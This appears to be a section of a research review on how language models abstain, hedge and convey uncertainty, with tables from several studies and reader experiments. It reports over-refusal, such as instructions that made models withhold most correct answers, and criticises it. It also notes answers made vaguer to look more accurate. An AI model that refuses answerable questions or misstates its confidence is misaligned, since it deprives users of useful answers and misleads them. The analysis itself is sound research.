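In practice, it matters whether new questions resemble the old ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used questions from a trivia collection to train a selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. On new questions from the same collection, the selector let through 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's own judgement let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the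 selector let through about 264 correct answers and the filter about 156, each with about 45 wrong ones. But on a second collection of questions, the same selector scored below a program that always abstains. Training the model itself to abstain, by rewarding it according to the stated threshold, brought no consistent gain.

### The cost of caution

Every method that withholds false answers also withholds some true ones. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many of each were withheld by asking for a best guess after each abstention. They used PopQA, a set of answerable questions about mostly obscure facts. This table converts their results for GPT-5 mini to numbers per 1,000 questions.

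| Instruction or method | Correct answers given | False answers given | Correct answers withheld | False answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 453 | 517 | 3 | 27 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 226 | 64 | 257 | 453 |
| Show only answers with high stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 83 | 353 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 86 | 350 |

I-CALM is a prompt that contains a request for a confidence score, principles such as telling the truth, and payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and 0.4 for abstaining. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence. On GPT-5 mini, I-CALM did slightly worse than simply abstaining whenever stated confidence fell below a cutoff, but on average across three models, it separated true from false answers better than the other methods.

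The plain instruction to admit uncertainty removed most of the false answers but also more than half of the correct ones. Compared with no special instruction, it produced 227 fewer correct answers and 453 fewer false ones, so it helps the user if a false answer does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is surely the case for medical questions, but it may not be for someone trying to recall the name of a film.

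Given the same instruction, Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, answered only 0.2% of the questions. It can't have lacked the answers to all the rest, so the wording must have caused most of the refusals, as the "I abstain" line did in Moon's experiment.

A model can also mislead by refusing to answer a question it would have answered correctly with high confidence. A reader who sees "I don't know" concludes that the model has no good answer, and may stop looking or assume that the fact is obscure. The refusal misrepresents the model's confidence as much as a confident guess does when the model has no basis for an answer. A count of false answers leaves out these refusals, so a developer who rewards a low count may get a model that refuses too much.

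Abstaining discards information even when it is justified. With a threshold of 75%, a user gets the same "I don't know" whether the model's best answer has a probability of 55% or 1%. Someone deciding which city's archives to search first for the painter's death certificate would want to know that the model's best answer was Lyon.

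## Can a written answer convey the model's uncertainty?

A model can give its best guess along with the guess's probability and the alternatives, instead of stating the guess flatly or replying "I don't know". This helps only if what the model writes matches its answer distribution and readers take it into account. Models match their distribution poorly if a user simply asks them to, but better if a program samples their answers first or developers train them for the task. The few experiments on readers suggest that hedges affect them weakly and unevenly.

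### One question, five forms of answer

Over many samples, the model from the earlier example gives Lyon as the painter's place of death 55% of the time, Paris 30% and Lille 15%. Its answer could take at least five forms.

| Form | Example | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | She died in Lyon. | One answer | Every probability and alternative |
| Percentage | Lyon (55% sure). | One answer and its probability | What makes up the other 45% |
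| Verbal hedge | She probably died in Lyon. | One answer and a rough probability | The exact figure and the alternatives |
| Weighted list | Lyon (55%), Paris (30%) or Lille (15%). | Every answer and its probability | Nothing, if the list is complete |
| Less specific claim | She died in France. | What the answers have in common | The cities and their probabilities |

The percentage is enough for someone deciding whether to travel to Lyon. Someone who has already searched the Lyon archives without success needs the list, which shows that Paris is now the best guess, with a probability of 67% (0.30 ÷ 0.45).

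A verbal hedge works only if the writer and the reader understand it the same way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models a ten-step scale on which "better than even" means 50% to 60%, "likely" means 60% to 70% and "almost certain" means more than 90%. On this scale, the model should call Lyon "better than even". A reader who has never seen the scale might take "probably" to mean 60% or 80%.

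### How SelfReflect scores a summary

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, an early version of the *SelfReflect* paper mentioned at the start, developed a score for how well a piece of text describes an answer distribution. Suppose a program draws 50 answers from a model, someone writes a summary *S* of them, and the model then gives one more answer, *B*. The summary is ideal if it is as useful for predicting *B* as the 50 answers are:

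*p*(*B* given the 50 answers) = *p*(*B* given *S*)

Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. For example, if you toss a coin of unknown bias, you can predict the next toss as well from the numbers of heads and tails as from the full sequence. "She died in Lyon" is not sufficient for the painter, because a reader can't tell from it that the model's next answer might be Paris. A summary that also mentioned Marseille would fail too, because the model never gives that answer.

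Comparing probabilities for whole sentences is hard. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal exactly when it leads to the same prediction as the 50 answers for every hidden word in a new answer. The score, called SelfReflect, uses this result:

1. The program draws a new answer, such as "She died in Paris", and hides one word, such as "Paris".
2. A second language model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary.
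3. The program computes the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. It averages this distance over the hidden words (leaving out common words such as "in"), over 50 new answers per question and over 1,000 questions. Lower scores are better.

After reading the 50 answers, the second model should give Lyon, Paris and Lille probabilities of about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. After reading only "She died in Lyon", it should give Lyon nearly 1. If any two different cities count as equally far apart, the distance is 0.45. After reading the weighted list, the distance should be close to zero. (Actual scores are much smaller, partly because the program flattens the probabilities to make allowance for synonyms.)

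To test the score, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash write better and worse summaries of the same answers. This table shows how often each method gave the better summary a better score. The last column is for a language model that simply rated the summaries.

| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Key facts altered | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Complete | Accurate, but missing some answers and details | 94.2% | 47.9% |
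| "Most likely … but could also be …" | Most common answer only | 95.0% | 24.8% |
| "Most likely … but could also be …" | Alternatives joined by "or" | 74.4% | 33.9% |
| Percentages | Alternatives joined by "or" | 83.5% | 38.0% |

SelfReflect is very good at detecting missing answers but less reliable at assessing the weights given to answers. The language model used as a judge rated the hedged summary above the bare answer in only a quarter of cases, so developers who train a model on such ratings could teach it to leave out its uncertainty.

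People largely agree with SelfReflect. Raters saw ten answers to a question and chose the better of two summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority of raters was 0.69, and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.72.

### Sampling first works better than asking

The team then tested whether 16 open models could describe their own answer distributions on three sets of 1,000 questions. Each model gave a plain answer, a summary of all the answers it considered possible, and a similar summary after reasoning step by step. It also summarised 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The table gives some of the SelfReflect scores, in thousandths.

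| Model | Plain answer | Asked for a summary | Asked to reason first | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |

Across the 16 models, asking for a summary improved the score by at most one point over the plain answer and worsened it by as much as 16 points. Summarising 20 samples improved the score for every model except the smallest. Four models trained to reason at length showed the same pattern. In a separate comparison, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model itself scored 88.

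The gains are consistent, but the scale has no natural unit, so it is hard to judge how much a drop from 91 to 84 matters. The plain answer is also hard to improve on, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions, and for those the plain answer is already the ideal summary.

When this model reasoned first, its summary listed several possibilities on 36% of the questions even though its samples for those questions all agreed. On another measure, the plain answer left out possibilities, giving only one answer when the samples contained several, which happened on 46% of all the questions. A model that lists alternatives without sampling may therefore be naming answers that sound plausible rather than answers it would actually give.

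A summary of 20 samples took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a plain answer. The summaries contained the correct answer more often, in 76.0% of cases compared with 71.3% for plain answers. Naming more answers makes it more likely that one of them is correct, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the summaries written after reasoning were even longer and contained the correct answer less often, in 74.1% of cases.

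SelfReflect does not penalise length, so a reply containing all 50 answers would probably score almost perfectly, but few people would want to read it.

### Training a model to list its alternatives

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoided repeated sampling by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write three different answers in one reply, each with a confidence score. The training reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the trained model listed tuberculosis (40%), pneumonia (30%) and bronchitis (30%).

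On medical cases, where several diagnoses could be correct, a list contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average and took 510 tokens. Three samples from a version trained to give one answer with a confidence level contained 0.65 on average and took 1,378 tokens. However, the first answer on the list was correct in only 43% of cases, versus 55% for the single-answer version.

The confidences were well calibrated for the medical cases but not for trivia questions with necessary information removed. On the trivia questions, the three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The list of Lyon, Paris and Lille has the same weakness if the model might be wrong about all three. A weighted list is complete only if it includes a probability for "somewhere else".

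### Matching words to confidence

The faithfulness score introduced earlier is 1 minus the average gap between how decisively a model states its claims and how confident it is in them. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates this probability. The paper measures confidence as the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim.

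To compare models, the paper averages the score over all confidence levels with equal weight, so a model that always writes decisively scores 0.5. In 2024, all five Gemini and GPT models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. With a request to hedge, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra. The models hedged more when asked, but often in the wrong places.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions and found much the same. Requests to express uncertainty helped, but their exact wording made little difference. Longer prompts that told models to reflect on their confidence raised scores by up to 61%. People preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

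*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) reported larger gains from training. The model writes its confidence after each sentence. For each question, the training program samples several responses and reinforces those whose stated confidences best match how consistently the model makes the same claims.

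The model also predicts what share of its confidences will match. If it predicts a share *f̂* and the true share is *f*, the program multiplies the reinforcement for a better-than-average response by

1 + (1 − (*f̂* − *f*)²)

A response gets double weight if its prediction is perfect and 1.75 times the weight if its prediction is off by 0.5. After training, another language model turns the numbers into hedges. The table uses a revised version of the faithfulness score.

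| Model and method | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with a MetaFaith prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a MetaFaith prompt | 0.70 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with it, confidence in numbers | 0.83 | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with it, confidence in words | 0.83 | 57% |

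The small model has less knowledge than the two large ones, but its written answers convey its confidence better. Part of its lead comes from training on almost the same quantity that the test measures, which the large models were not trained on. Putting the numbers into words hardly lowered its score, and it lowered the score of a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, only from 0.84 to 0.82.

A model's confidence can also change separately from how it expresses that confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, changed models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisively they wrote.

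### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge hedges by their effect on readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the merged paragraph would state those percentages. Llama 2 then learned to write such merged paragraphs directly, without generating many samples first.

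In the second step, a program played the reader. It read a paragraph and forecast the answer to a question, and the model's reward was

log(probability that the reader gives to the correct answer)

Suppose the true odds for the painter's city are 55% for Lyon and 30% and 15% for the other two. A paragraph that leads the reader to those odds has an expected reward of −0.97. A paragraph that leaves the reader 98% sure of Lyon and 1% sure of each of the others has an expected reward of −2.08. The accurate odds always have the highest expected reward, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

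Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version trained only for factual accuracy, and the trained model was about as accurate as that version. Its readers' forecasts were also about as well calibrated as those of GPT-4's readers, although GPT-4 made far fewer factual errors. This is the best evidence that a written answer can convey uncertainty to people. However, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the result shows what people can learn from a hedged text when they rely on it completely.

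### Making a claim less specific

A writer can also make a claim vaguer until it is likely enough to be true. For the painter, "Lyon" has a probability of 0.55, "Lyon or Paris" 0.85 and "France" 1. A program that requires a probability of at least 0.8 would return "Lyon or Paris", and one that requires 0.9 would return "France".

These model probabilities may be wrong, but conformal calibration, described earlier for images, can correct for that. It starts with 99 questions whose answers are known. For each question, a program lists the model's claims from specific to vague, so that each claim is true whenever the one before it is, and ends with a claim that is certainly true. The program then records the probability that the model gives to the first true claim on the list. The cutoff is the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded probabilities. For a new question of the same kind, the program returns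 the most specific claim whose probability is at least the cutoff. This claim is true at least 90% of the time.

If the model is overconfident, the recorded values are higher, so the cutoff rises and the answers become vaguer. The guarantee covers truth but not usefulness, because a program could meet it by answering "somewhere in Europe" to every question about painters. As with images, the guarantee holds only on average, so answers about obscure painters may be wrong much more than 10% of the time.

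Vagueness can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In a test on biographies, Band and colleagues were surprised that their model was more accurate after its first training step than the version trained for factual accuracy. They attribute this to its less precise claims, which still counted as correct. Accuracy comparisons therefore also need to account for how informative each answer is.

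In the 2024 tests, telling models to give a less specific answer when unsure had little effect on faithfulness, with scores between 0.51 and 0.54. But the score can't show whether the instruction worked. Because it weights every confidence level equally, a model that switched to safer claims and stated them all decisively would still score about 0.5.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

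Most of these methods compare the text with the model's own answers, not with the facts. If a painter died in Geneva but the model answers "Lyon" in every sample, the sentence "She certainly died in Lyon" faithfully conveys the model's confidence even though it is false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and note that only better knowledge can remove them.

Being faithful to the model and being calibrated to the facts can require different numbers. Suppose a model answers "Lyon" in 55% of samples, but its answers at that level of consistency are right only 30% of the time. A faithful report gives 55%, and a calibrated one gives 30%. Someone looking for a death certificate needs the 30%, because the 55% is mainly useful for predicting what the model would say if they asked again.

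Improving either faithfulness or the accuracy of a model's confidence can worsen the other. Liu and colleagues tested two methods designed to make confidence track accuracy. On questions about obscure facts, the methods reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. In the 2026 study, adding the self-prediction to Llama 3.1 8B's training raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, but it also increased the squared gap between the model's confidence and the facts from 0.20 to 0.26.

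Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is still the more achievable goal, because a model can detect that its answers vary without knowing which is true. They also simulate removing errors by withholding answers instead of hedging. Their simulated model is well calibrated and wrong on 25% of questions, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as in published tests. Reducing the errors to 5% means withholding 52% of the correct answers, while hedging keeps them all and marks the doubtful ones.

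This argument is convincing only when consistency is a reasonable guide to truth. As an earlier section described, it usually is for base models giving short answers, but chatbots' confidence is less reliable. Yona and colleagues also propose calling only confident errors hallucinations. By that definition, developers could reduce hallucinations by adding hedges without making any answer more accurate, so they would need to report the number of wrong answers separately.

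### How readers respond

A 2024 user study by Kim and others (not the team behind HalluGen) suggests that verbal hedges can reduce overreliance on language models when people look for information. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews such experiments, also concludes that uncertainty language can change how much people rely on a model. It adds that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when the sources give little support.

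*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that how confident advice seems and how well people use it can change separately. Participants received advice about moves in a board game, some of it wrong. They accepted wrong moves 21.2 percentage points less often with "described" advice than with "generic" advice, a relative reduction of about 27%, although both kinds seemed equally confident. Hedged advice seemed 24.9 points less confident than advice given with a visible board, but decision quality in the two conditions was statistically indistinguishable. A developer who measured only how confident the advice seemed would have missed the first improvement and expected a difference in decisions that the experiment did not find.

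People's confidence may also depend only slightly on the system's certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received an explanation of the system's uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict, and some no explanation. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on their confidence. When the system's certainty was low instead of high, their confidence was about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale.

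General warnings seem even weaker. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice paragraphs with various AI disclaimers. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. That trust may be justified if the advice is good, and the ratings alone don't show whether people made worse decisions. But if every answer carries the same disclaimer or hedge, readers can't use it to decide which answers to doubt.

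### Why models hedge too little or in the wrong places

Much of the text that models learn from expresses little doubt, and later training can reward certainty. Under right-or-wrong scoring, "Lyon" and "Lyon (55% sure)" both earn 0.55 on average, so reporting confidence doesn't raise the score. If human raters also prefer decisive answers, the hedged answer scores lower.

Puri and colleagues describe a simple correction that subtracts from the reward the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. For an answer that is right 55% of the time, the expected reward is then 0.30 if the model states 55% and 0.10 if it states 100%. On the medical cases, this reduced the average gap between the stated confidence in the top answer and its accuracy from 34 percentage points to 2. On programming tasks, the gap fell only from 56 points to 53.

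Yona and colleagues point out that training on fixed examples of hedged text may also teach a model to express doubt about something it knows, or certainty about something it doesn't, because the right hedge depends on what that particular model knows at that stage of training. A model may instead learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name, without using its own confidence.

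Later training can also help. In the *MetaFaith* tests, instruction-trained models generally followed requests to hedge more faithfully than their base versions did. A base model may have better-calibrated probabilities and still be unable to put them into words when a user asks.

Yona and colleagues suggest narrow hedges, for example on a single date or line of code, in response to the objection that users dislike hedging. A model that has high confidence that the painter died in France in 1840 but is uncertain about the city could state the country and year plainly and hedge only "Lyon".
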